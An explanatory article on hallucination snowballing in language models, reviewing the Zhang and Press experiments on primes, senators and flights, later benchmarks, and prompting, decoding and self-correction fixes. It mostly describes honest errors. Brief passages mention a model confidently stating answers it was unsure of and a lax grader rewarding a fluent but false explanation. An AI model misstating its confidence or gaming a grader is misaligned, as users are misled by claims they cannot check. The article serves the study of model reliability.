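# Reducing hallucination snowballing with prompts, and why no general fix is known

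## How one early mistake leads a language model into more

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, presents as fact. In hallucination snowballing, a model makes a false statement early in an answer and then produces more false statements that support it, including some that the model rejects when a user asks about them separately. Snowballing matters to people who write prompts because the later errors depend on the text of the conversation, which the user partly controls.

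Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it is not, and gave as its reason that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* calls the false factorization a *snowballed hallucination*, meaning a false supporting claim that the same model rejects when asked about it separately.

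The answer contains two errors with different causes. The first is the word "No", which GPT-4 produced before writing out any working. The second is the factorization. After a denial that 9677 is prime, the natural next step is to give its factors, but 9677 is prime, so any factorization into smaller numbers would be false.

### One token at a time

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program adds that token to the end of the text. The model then reads the lengthened text and repeats the process. Its *context* is everything it reads at a given step, including the user's question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the part of the answer it has already written. A *fresh session* is a new conversation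 whose context contains none of that earlier output.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = ∏ P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t-1))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y_t is the token at position t, and the product runs over all positions. The vertical bar means "given". For a three-token answer, the formula is P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × P(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2). The first token depends only on the prompt, and each later token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it.

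In the example, x is the question about 9677 and y_1 is "No". Every factor after the first is conditioned on both the question and "No". The formula has no separate term for the chance that an earlier token was a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gave "No" a probability of 55% and "Yes" 45%. Once the selection rule picks "No", the text contains only that word, with no record of how close the choice was.

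An error already in the text also serves as evidence for what comes next. In a model's training text, a passage that begins "No, this number is not prime" was usually written by someone who had found a factor, and the factor usually follows. A model that predicts text should therefore raise the probability of a factorization after those words, and raise it again after "It can be factored into". This inference works well when the opening is true, but when the opening is false it leads to an invented factorization, which then becomes part of the context and evidence for the text that follows.

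This outcome is not inevitable under the formula, because the question stays in the context at every step and a model could assign a high probability to a sentence that withdraws the first answer. In the conference version of the same paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) saw GPT-4 correct itself this way in a small number of cases. Explaining why this was rare requires looking at what models learn in training.

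### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Researchers have often attributed hallucination to gaps in what a model has learned. A survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, gives an example of a factual hallucination in which a model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona. If the model gives the same wrong name no matter how or when the question comes up, it most likely never reliably learned the right one. The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which the system searches documents or the web for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context.

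The false factorization of 9677 is a different kind of failure, because GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677 when asked separately. A document stating that fact would have added nothing the model lacked. Retrieval might still have helped earlier, since a list of primes in the context could have prevented the wrong "No" that the model went on to justify. So retrieval can stop some snowballs from starting, even though missing knowledge is not what keeps them going.

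To tell the two failures apart, Zhang and colleagues took the false claim from the answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. The new session matters because the original conversation contains the claim, which makes the model more likely to agree with it. The researchers counted the claim as snowballed only if the model rejected it in the new session. If the model accepted it, the error may well reflect missing knowledge.

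A single rejection is weak evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge. Only one whole number in thirteen is divisible by 13, so a model that answered "no" to every question about divisibility by 13 would usually be right. The main evidence is the wider experiment of 1,500 questions about primes, US senators and airline routes, in which GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims. Some of those rejections also gave the correct fact, which guessing would not easily explain.

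Snowballing also differs from one of the categories in the *Siren's Song* survey, which distinguishes hallucinations that conflict with the user's input, with established facts, or with the model's own earlier text. Its example of a conflict with earlier text is an answer that first discusses Adam Silver, the commissioner of the American basketball league, and later calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor. In a snowballed answer, by contrast, the later statements are wrong because they stay consistent with an earlier mistake. Instructing a model to stay consistent might reduce contradictions like the Silver example, but it would either leave snowballing unchanged or make it worse.

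### What models see in training

In the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. At each position t, the training procedure shows the model the preceding tokens of the human text, y*_1 … y*_(t-1), and adjusts it to give the true next token, y*_t, a higher probability. If the model's best guess at one position is wrong, the history for the next position still contains the human author's token instead of that guess.

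During training, a language model learns to continue human-written text, which may itself contain factual errors. In use, it has to continue from tokens it produced itself, including any mistakes in them. Specialists call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Zhang and colleagues consider it the likely cause of snowballing, and cite earlier research that linked it to compounding errors in machine translation and open-ended writing.

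They offer this as an explanation but did not test it by training models in different ways. It also fits the first phase of training better than the later ones. Developers now commonly continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and receives a score for them, so current models are also trained on answers that contain their own mistakes. Whether they learn to recover from those mistakes depends on what the scoring rewards. A grader who does not check the arithmetic could give a high score to a snowballed explanation that reads well and ends in a definite answer.

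A second gap is in the training text. A person drafting an answer may notice a mistake and start again, but the published version seldom shows this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on finished texts therefore has few examples of writers withdrawing false claims, and that this biases it towards treating what it has already written as correct. This is plausible but, again, a hypothesis. The web does contain some corrections, for instance in forum threads and worked solutions, and GPT-4 must have learned its occasional self-corrections from some source.

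The two gaps would need different fixes. More training on the model's own output could reduce exposure bias by giving the model practice with its own errors. The missing drafts would have shown what writers do after an error, and a model could practise on its own output indefinitely without learning to retract anything if no example or reward favoured retraction. Users cannot make either fix. Zhang and colleagues noted in the 2023 version that fixing the underlying problem might take more than changes made while the model is in use.

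Snowballing is hard to attribute to one stage of a model's development or use. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination into those that arise from the data, from training and from *inference*, when the finished model produces text, and it allows these categories to overlap. The false factorization appears at inference and depends on one particular context, but the tendency to continue from a false statement as if it were true comes from the data and the training.

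### How often current models fabricate

GPT-4's successors are far better at arithmetic and at most other things, but they still fabricate at high rates when the questions are hard enough. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The instructions required the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge looked up the sources, read them in full where it could, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it.

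The table gives the average rates for two of the strongest models in the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These figures do not describe everyday use, because Fan and colleagues chose subjects on which little text exists. They did so because older tests had become too easy. They note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% on a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics. The averages also mix two measures. In the legal, research and medical parts, the rate is the share of claims that failed the check, while in programming it is the share of whole answers that contained at least one invented package, import or function. The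 judge is also imperfect. In a trial on a little over 120 claims, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the cited source was right and 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim.

Web search reduced faulty references more than it reduced claims that the cited source did not support. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% when it could search. For GPT-5.2-thinking, that share fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still had content that the cited source did not support. A model can evidently find the right document and still misreport what it contains.

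Newer models have replaced both of these, but their developers still report related faults. Anthropic's July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5 described "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that when Claude Mythos 5.1 had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Snowballing can start from a confident wrong answer, though neither finding is about snowballing itself.

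*HalluHard* counts fabrications of every origin, so its totals cannot show how many were snowballed, but the changes across turns offer some evidence. In the three parts of the test that required citations, the fabrication rate rose as the conversations went on, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. That supports their explanation, but repetition of this kind can account for only some of the errors. In programming, the rate fell over the turns, apparently because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones that left less room for invention.

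*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, shows a sharper contrast. GPT-5 answered wrongly 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one, a sixfold difference, although the first figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 27.1% to 50.0%). The four other models answered wrongly 35% to 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 8% to 22% of the time after a correct one.

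Snowballing would produce such a gap, but so would differences in difficulty between conversations. A patient with a rare condition is likely to ask several questions about it, and a model that lacks the knowledge to answer the first will probably lack it for the second. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to hold the questions fixed and change only the errors in the model's history. Researchers later tried to do this in work on *self-conditioning*, the rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors.

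## The experiment with primes, senators and flights

Most of the evidence that models reject their own supporting claims comes from a single study. Zhang and colleagues named hallucination snowballing in a 2023 preprint that tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 added Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat and a March 2024 rerun of the two OpenAI models. OpenAI and Meta have since replaced all three models, and current ones may score very differently on the same questions.

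### Why the first word is often wrong

Zhang and colleagues predicted snowballing for questions that meet two conditions. One is *initial committal*, in which the model states its answer before doing the reasoning the answer requires. Models tend to do this on yes/no questions because people usually say "yes" or "no" first and explain afterwards, and models learn the same pattern. In the experiment, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's. The remaining answers often gave a verdict within the first few words.

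The other condition is that the question is *inherently sequential*, meaning that it takes too many successive steps to solve before the first token. GPT-4 and the other models are transformers, neural networks that produce each token by passing their input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but a longer chain of flights takes more successive steps to follow. A model can spread those steps over many tokens by writing out its working, but it gets only one pass through the layers if it answers in its first token.

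Either condition alone would do little harm. A model can safely start with "Yes" when someone asks whether Paris is in France, and it can work through a hard question if it gives its answer at the end.

Zhang and colleagues base their claim about successive steps on a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) that a transformer with limited numerical precision cannot, in a single step, solve any problem outside a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if a circuit of fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any size, as long as the circuit can be wider for larger inputs. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that determining whether a route exists between two points in a network is outside TC0. The argument is weaker for primes, because nobody has shown that testing whether a number is prime is as hard as the route problem. Zhang and colleagues make no such argument for the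 questions about senators, which mainly require a model to recall a state's senators and check where each one studied.

The proof also establishes little about questions of a particular size, because the limit applies only above a certain level of difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. There are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, the range they used, and a large network could in principle memorise them all. The theory therefore makes it plausible that GPT-4 would fail on these questions in one step, but does not prove that failure was unavoidable.

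### The questions and the checks

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The correct answer is the same throughout each set, so supporting a wrong answer always requires the same kind of false claim, which the researchers could then extract and test.

The questions in the first set are about whether a number is prime. Each number is a randomly chosen prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer is always "Yes". When asked about 9791, GPT-4 answered that it was not prime and could be factored into 13 × 751, but that product is 9763.

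The questions in the second set are about whether a US senator ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Zhang and colleagues paired the states with well-known universities, excluding the ones that have educated the most members of Congress. They then removed by hand every pair that matched a real senator, so the correct answer is always "No". When they asked about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered "Yes" and named John P. Hale. Hale did represent New Hampshire, but he went to Bowdoin College.

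The third set gives the model a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, named by letters, and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The cities form two separate networks of seven. In each network, one city has flights to two others, each of which has flights to two more. The question always asks about a route from the starting city of one network to an end point of the other, so the correct answer is again "No". In one example, GPT-4 claimed there was a route from F to I and listed five flights: F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B and B to I. Four were on the list, but GPT-4 had invented the flight from K to G, which would have joined the two networks.

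All 500 flight questions use this layout with different letters, so they are more like one question asked 500 times. A person could solve any of them by following six flights.

In the first of the experiment's two stages, each model answered the question as a user would normally ask it, with no examples and no request for reasoning. The researchers used *greedy decoding*, in which the program always picks the most probable token. Every wrong answer came with a justification.

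In the second stage, the researchers opened a new session with the same model and asked it a *verification question*, a short question that tests one claim from an earlier answer. For 9791, they asked separately whether it was divisible by 13 and by 751, and GPT-4 answered "No" both times. For the flights, they repeated the list and asked whether K to G was a valid flight, and GPT-4 correctly said it was not. The researchers picked out the false flights by hand. For the other two sets, they used GPT-3.5 to extract the factors and the senators' names, and found no mistakes in the 30 examples they checked from each set.

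The senator checks fit the original claims less closely. In its full answer about Hale, GPT-4 correctly said that he graduated from Bowdoin in 1827, but added that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. When asked in the verification question whether the University of Pennsylvania was his alma mater, GPT-4 said no and named Bowdoin. Both replies could come from a model that consistently treats Bowdoin as Hale's college and wrongly places him at the law school afterwards. The experiment counts this as a recognised error, although GPT-4 never had to judge the claim about the law school.

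### Error rates and snowball rates

The *snowball rate* is the share of a model's wrong answers whose supporting claim the model rejects when asked about it separately:

snowball rate = wrong answers with a rejected supporting claim ÷ all wrong answers

On the primes, GPT-4 gave 374 wrong answers and rejected its own factors in 346 of those cases, a snowball rate of 92.5%. On a senator question, GPT-4 wrongly said that Willis Smith of North Carolina attended Dartmouth College. This answer did not count as snowballed because GPT-4 confirmed the claim in the fresh session and added a graduation year.

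The table gives both rates, recalculated from the counts that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Model | Flights: wrong | Flights: snowball rate | Primes: wrong | Primes: snowball rate | Senators: wrong | Senators: snowball rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 82.0% | 96.6% | 67.8% | 36.9% | 30.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 88.4% | 94.3% | 74.8% | 92.5% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 97.4% | 97.3% | 49.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% | 97.0% |
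| GPT-3.5 (March 2024) | 97.0% | 95.7% | 94.6% | 99.4% | 74.2% or 94.2% | 97.8% or 77.1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2024) | 76.2% | 93.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 52.6% | 90.1% |

The study's best-known results are average snowball rates of 67% for GPT-3.5, 87% for GPT-4 and 94% for LLaMA-2-70B-chat. Each is the plain average of a model's rates on the three sets. The GPT-3.5 figures contain an error, because the paper lists 98 of 153 senator claims as 68.6%, but that fraction is 64.1%. Using 64.1% would lower the average to 65.8%. The error could also be in the count, since 105 of 153 is 68.6%.

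The rerun has a larger discrepancy. The paper's list of errors gives 371 wrong answers about senators for GPT-3.5, but its list of snowballed claims gives 471. If 371 is correct, GPT-3.5 was wrong 74.2% of the time and had a snowball rate of 97.8%. If 471 is correct, the figures are 94.2% and 77.1%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result that the models rejected most of the false claims.

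Results varied considerably around the averages. GPT-3.5 rejected its false factors in only 36.9% of cases in 2023, so by the study's definition most of its false factorizations were not snowballed. The snowball rate also does not reflect how often a model is wrong, so measuring how common the whole pattern was requires combining the two rates. GPT-4 gave a wrong answer and later rejected its supporting claim on 1,086 of the 1,500 questions, or 72.4%. The share was 63.1% for LLaMA-2-70B-chat and 41.3% for GPT-3.5.

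### Could a lean towards one answer explain the results?

A model that guessed at random on yes/no questions would be wrong about half the time. GPT-4 was wrong 83.4% of the time in 2023, so its inability to solve the questions in one step cannot fully explain its errors. It must also have leaned towards the wrong answers. Every question in a set has the same correct answer, so this lean can push the model towards the wrong answer on all 500 questions.

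The same tendency to answer "No" could also raise the snowball rate on the primes. A model that answered "No" to every question about numbers would get all 500 primes wrong and then reject every factor it had proposed, so its error rate and snowball rate would both be 100%. GPT-4 came close in March 2024, with an error rate of 98.8% and a snowball rate of 96.8%.

An early version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used the 500 primes from Zhang and colleagues to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, criticised the test for using only primes and added 500 *composite* numbers, which are whole numbers with factors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version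 called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The apparent collapse in GPT-4's ability was mostly a change in its default guess.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test. When the prompt asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4 was right 59.6% of the time in March and 51.0% in June, against 50% for random guessing. Even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the June version usually gave a bare answer, and it called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two shares it adds together, 49.9% and 48.8%, make 98.7%.)

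The March result helps interpret the original experiment, which Zhang and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. In that experiment, GPT-4 was right on 25.2% of the primes. If the March version did about as well on the prime half of the new test, it must have been right on about 94% of the composites to reach 59.6% overall. It would then have called 25% of primes and 6% of composites prime, which suggests that it strongly favoured the answer "composite" and was only slightly able to tell the two apart. This is a rough estimate because the prompts were worded differently. Even that slight ability may have come from easy cases, because Chen and colleagues picked their composites at random and many were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30.

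Whether the model leaned towards "prime" or "composite" evidently depended on the prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March version leaned towards "prime" when the prompt asked for reasoning, whereas GPT-4 mostly answered "composite" to the direct questions of Zhang and colleagues. A preference for the word "No" doesn't fully explain the lean. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about whether any of three primes was *not* prime, the correct answer became "No", and GPT-4 still got most of the questions wrong.

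The other two sets are harder to explain this way. A model gets a flight question wrong by answering "Yes", and must then answer "No" to reject the flight it invented. A model that always answered "No" would get every flight and senator question right, while one that always answered "Yes" would get them all wrong but never reject a claim. Neither could produce GPT-4's flight results, which were an error rate of 88.4% and a snowball rate of 94.3%.

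A more complicated habit could still produce them, such as a tendency to answer "Yes" when asked whether something exists and "No" when asked to confirm a specific detail. The changes between 2023 and March 2024 fit the idea that each model's tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" depended on the type of question. GPT-4 became worse on primes but better on flights and senators, as it would if it answered "No" more often on all three. GPT-3.5 became worse on all three, so it must have moved towards "No" on primes and towards "Yes" on the other two.

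To rule out such habits, the researchers would have needed to ask the models about true claims as well as false ones. Let h be the share of false claims to which a model answers "No", and f the share of true claims to which it also answers "No". The experiment measured h, but evidence of knowledge comes from the difference, h − f. On the primes, GPT-4's h was 92.5%. If its f was 5%, it could tell real factors from invented ones very well, but if f was 90%, it could hardly do so at all. The researchers could easily have measured f by asking whether 13 divides 9763, which it does, or whether a flight on the list is valid. Neither version of the paper reports such a test or includes composite numbers in the main experiment.

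Partial evidence suggests that GPT-4's rejections were more than a habit. The senator checks included a second question about whether the person had represented the state, and the correct answer was sometimes "Yes". In the published examples, GPT-4 confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire and denied that he had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 got both answers right across the full set.

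In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) took cases in which models, including Llama models, had given senators the wrong college, and searched a large public collection of web text for the correct one. They often found it. Meta does not disclose what it trained the Llama models on, so the collection was a stand-in for their training data, and a model does not reliably learn every fact in its training text. Still, the finding makes it more likely that the models had the information and failed to use it.

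The objection therefore weakens the result for primes considerably and the results for flights and senators less. It mainly concerns whether the models had knowledge that contradicted their false claims. Regardless of why GPT-4 began with "No", it then gave a specific, false factorization, which would have misled a reader who trusted the explanation.

### What later studies add

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of both stages on models from 2025 or 2026. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander and colleagues repeated the first stage with all three sets on 14 models, the newest of which were GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. They told the models to answer yes or no before giving support, which forces initial committal. On the combined sets, GPT-4 Turbo had a hallucination score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B had 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is worse. RedPajama-3B, a small and much weaker model, had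 the best score at 0.39. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of skill, and it again suggests that a model's score on these questions depends heavily on whether it tends to answer yes or no. The researchers did not ask the models to check their own claims, so their results do not include a snowball rate.

*SCE* (2025), a study of combining answers from several models, also reused the primes and senators. But it supplied the wrong answers from a template, so it could not show how often a model would produce them itself.

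Two studies from 2026 look for the same effect in newer models with other methods. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had open models write long factual answers and checked each claim against the web. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported than if the claim before it was supported. The ratio of the two probabilities rose from 1.08 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 in a model with 8 billion. The effect remained in answers that contained both kinds of claim, which makes it less likely that hard topics alone produced it.

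Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster, based on the ratio between the chance of an unsupported claim after an unsupported one and the chance after a supported one. However, the larger model made fewer errors in both situations. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives a chance after an unsupported claim of roughly 80% in the smallest model and 50% in the larger one. The ratio rose because errors after a supported claim fell faster. The study is a single-author preprint, and it does not test whether the models would reject the later claims if asked separately.

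Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, came closer to the original design. They collected 111 answers in which one of three recent models, including a reasoning model, had made a factual error and then made further claims. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, often about obscure subjects. The researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and had the model write the rest of the answer again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

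Replacing the first wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well as correcting it, so the improvement cannot have come from the correct fact being true, and the result is not strong support for snowballing. Sadi and colleagues also asked the models for the original fact on its own, to check whether they could have answered correctly but had committed to the wrong answer too early. The models were right on only 2 of the 111 items.

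This is consistent with the 2023 results because the two studies checked different things. Zhang and colleagues asked about the false claims a model had generated to support its answer, while Sadi and colleagues asked about the fact it had originally got wrong. A model may lack information about which college a little-known politician attended but still be able to reject some of the false details it generated afterwards. On obscure subjects, the first error usually seems to come from missing knowledge, so asking the same model again in a new session is unlikely to produce the right answer.

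## Step-by-step prompts, other sampling and learning to backtrack

Zhang and colleagues blamed the first error in their experiment on the models answering before they had done any reasoning. If they were right, a model that reasons first should make far fewer mistakes. They tested this with *step-by-step prompting*, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. They added "Let's think step by step" to the end of every question about primes, senators and flights.

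### What step-by-step prompting fixed

The added sentence nearly solved the problem for GPT-4. Its wrong answers fell from 435 to 0 on the senator questions, from 374 to 37 on the primes and from 442 to 21 on the flights. GPT-3.5 also answered every senator question correctly and got only 2 of the prime questions wrong, but it still got 27.8% of the flight questions wrong.

LLaMA-2-70B-chat gave 1,003 wrong answers out of 1,500 with the step-by-step prompt and 1,000 without it, so the prompt did not help overall. The model did better on questions about flights and senators, but its error rate on questions about primes rose from 49.6% to 73.4%. Writing out the steps only helps a model that gets most of them right, and LLaMA-2 presumably did not.

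Some of GPT-4's improvement on primes may come from the tendency to answer "prime" that Narayanan and Kapoor saw when the prompt asked for reasoning. But a general tendency to answer "Yes" would have lowered its accuracy on the flight and senator questions, and it improved on those too.

The error rates are also based only on final answers. Zhang and colleagues noted in their 2023 preprint that the models sometimes reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, so a user who read the steps could still see false statements.

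GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58, and its snowballed ones fell from 1,086 to 55, about a twentieth as many. Yet the average snowball rate, the share of wrong answers that were snowballed, rose from 87% to 94.9%. A prompt that prevents first mistakes reduces snowballed errors and total errors together, so the rate would fall only if the model also stopped building on the mistakes it still made.

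One of GPT-3.5's flight answers shows this happening partway through the reasoning. At its third step, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three options from city E, when the list contained only two. It named the two real flights, invented a third to city C, and relied on that flight in its next step. In a fresh session, it rejected the invented flight. This is initial committal on a small scale, because GPT-3.5 gave the number of flights before listing them.

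### Three questions at once

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the prompt had worked because their questions were simple, so they wrote 500 composite questions for each subject. These asked whether any of three numbers was not prime, which of three states had had a senator from a given university, or which of three pairs of cities had a route between them. All the numbers were meant to be prime, and none of the states or city pairs was meant to qualify. (The sample question about primes includes 2171, which is 13 × 167. If the dataset contains similar slips, the researchers will have marked some correct answers wrong.)

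With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 got 60.2% of the composite questions wrong and GPT-4 got 56.9%, with average snowball rates of 66.5% and 77.7%. The paper summarises this as more than half of the answers wrong and over 65% of those snowballed, but that is true only of the averages. GPT-4 got 40.0% of the flight questions wrong, and GPT-3.5 had a snowball rate of 40.2% on primes.

A question with three parts gives a model three chances to fail, so some increase in the error rate was inevitable. If a model gets a single question wrong with probability e, and its errors are independent, it gets at least one of three wrong with probability 1 − (1 − e)³. The table compares that prediction with the results.

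| Model | Questions | Wrong, one at a time | Predicted for three | Wrong, three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Flights | 27.8% | 62.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Primes | 0.4% | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Senators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4 | Flights | 4.2% | 12.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4 | Primes | 7.4% | 20.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | Senators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.2% |

Every result is far above the prediction, so combining the questions must have made each part harder. When Zhang and colleagues read the answers, they found that initial committal had returned despite the prompt. They did not report results for the composite questions without the prompt, so the prompt may still have helped.

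Based on these figures, a user with several such questions would probably do better to ask them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also mention the option of including worked examples in the prompt to show the model when to reason and when to answer. They did not test this, and they point out that the user would need to know in advance what reasoning the question requires.

### Changing how the program picks tokens

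Because snowballing starts with a single badly chosen token, a different selection rule might avoid it. The main experiment used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature t, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws a token according to these new probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and values near 0 approach greedy decoding.

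A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely openings more often, including ones that start with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, but the error and snowball rates changed little. GPT-4's average error rate stayed between 81% and 84% and GPT-3.5's between 58% and 61%, while LLaMA-2's rose slightly.

Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 were unlikely to help a model that strongly preferred the wrong answer. Both are below 1, so they favour the top token more than the model's own probabilities do. If a model gives "No" a probability of 95% and "Yes" 5%, the program will pick "No" about 99% of the time at 0.6 and 96% of the time at 0.9. A temperature above 1 would produce "Yes" more often, but only by chance, since the model would still not have worked out the answer.

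*Top-k sampling* draws only from the k most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling* draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. Zhang and colleagues did not test either method, arguing that both narrow the choice of tokens and so can only make the model more likely to commit to an answer immediately. For example, if "No" has a probability of 70%, "Yes" 26% and "Let's" 4%, top-k sampling with k = 2 removes "Let's", the only opening that leads to reasoning first. The argument assumes that "Yes" and "No" are the most probable openings, as they were in this experiment.

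*Beam search* looked more promising because it postpones the choice. The program keeps several partial answers, extends each, and retains those with the highest total probability. It can therefore drop a wrong opening later if everything that follows is improbable. Suppose "No" has a probability of 55% and "Yes" 45%. If the best continuation has a probability of 10% after "No" and 40% after "Yes", the totals are 5.5% and 18%, so the program chooses the answer beginning with "Yes".

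Snowballing undermines beam search because a model that readily writes a false factorization after "No" gives that continuation a high probability. Suppose "No" starts at 55% and "Yes" at 45%. If the continuation after each has a probability of 40%, the totals are 22% and 18%, so beam search still picks "No". Beam search can only use signs of error that affect the probabilities while the model is writing, and in this experiment those signs appeared when the researchers asked separately.

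Zhang and colleagues tried beam search with 10 beams on LLaMA-2 only, because OpenAI did not offer it for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The average error rate was 66.67%, the same as with greedy decoding, but the rate for each subject changed. Errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, and errors on senators rose from 53.0% to 73.0%. Both changes would follow if the model had answered "Yes" more often.

The flight result is unreliable because the paper lists 459 wrong answers in one place and 495 in another. Both numbers also appear in the results for temperature 0.6, which suggests a copying mistake. If 495 is correct, the average error rate was 69.1%, and the model answered "Yes" more often on all three subjects.

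Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting and alternative decoding cannot fully fix snowballing. Their evidence shows only that one general-purpose sentence in the prompt and a few standard decoding settings did not fix it in models from 2023. It doesn't rule out better prompts, and the sentence they tested removed most of the errors on single questions for two of the three models.

### Asking the model to look again

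*Backtracking* means withdrawing and correcting an earlier statement within the same answer. Zhang and colleagues proposed teaching models to do this by training them on examples that contain a question, a wrong solution, a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then the right solution. They related the idea to an existing prompt used to make a model review its previous answer for problems.

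Soon after the preprint, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that such prompts often made answers worse. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

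Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they used the answer key to stop the review once the answer was right, which protected correct answers from revision. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, and its changes were more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

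This is consistent with the high snowball rates. Zhang and colleagues asked about one claim in a fresh session, whereas Huang and colleagues asked for a general review in the same conversation as the answer. A model can reject 13 as a factor of 9677 when asked directly and still fail to pick out that claim to check during a general review.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, examined whether it matters who appears to have made the mistake. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the part of the answer the model had supposedly already written. In one example the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. A model corrected this when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when the error was in its own answer. Tsui measured the difference as a *blind spot*:

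blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length.

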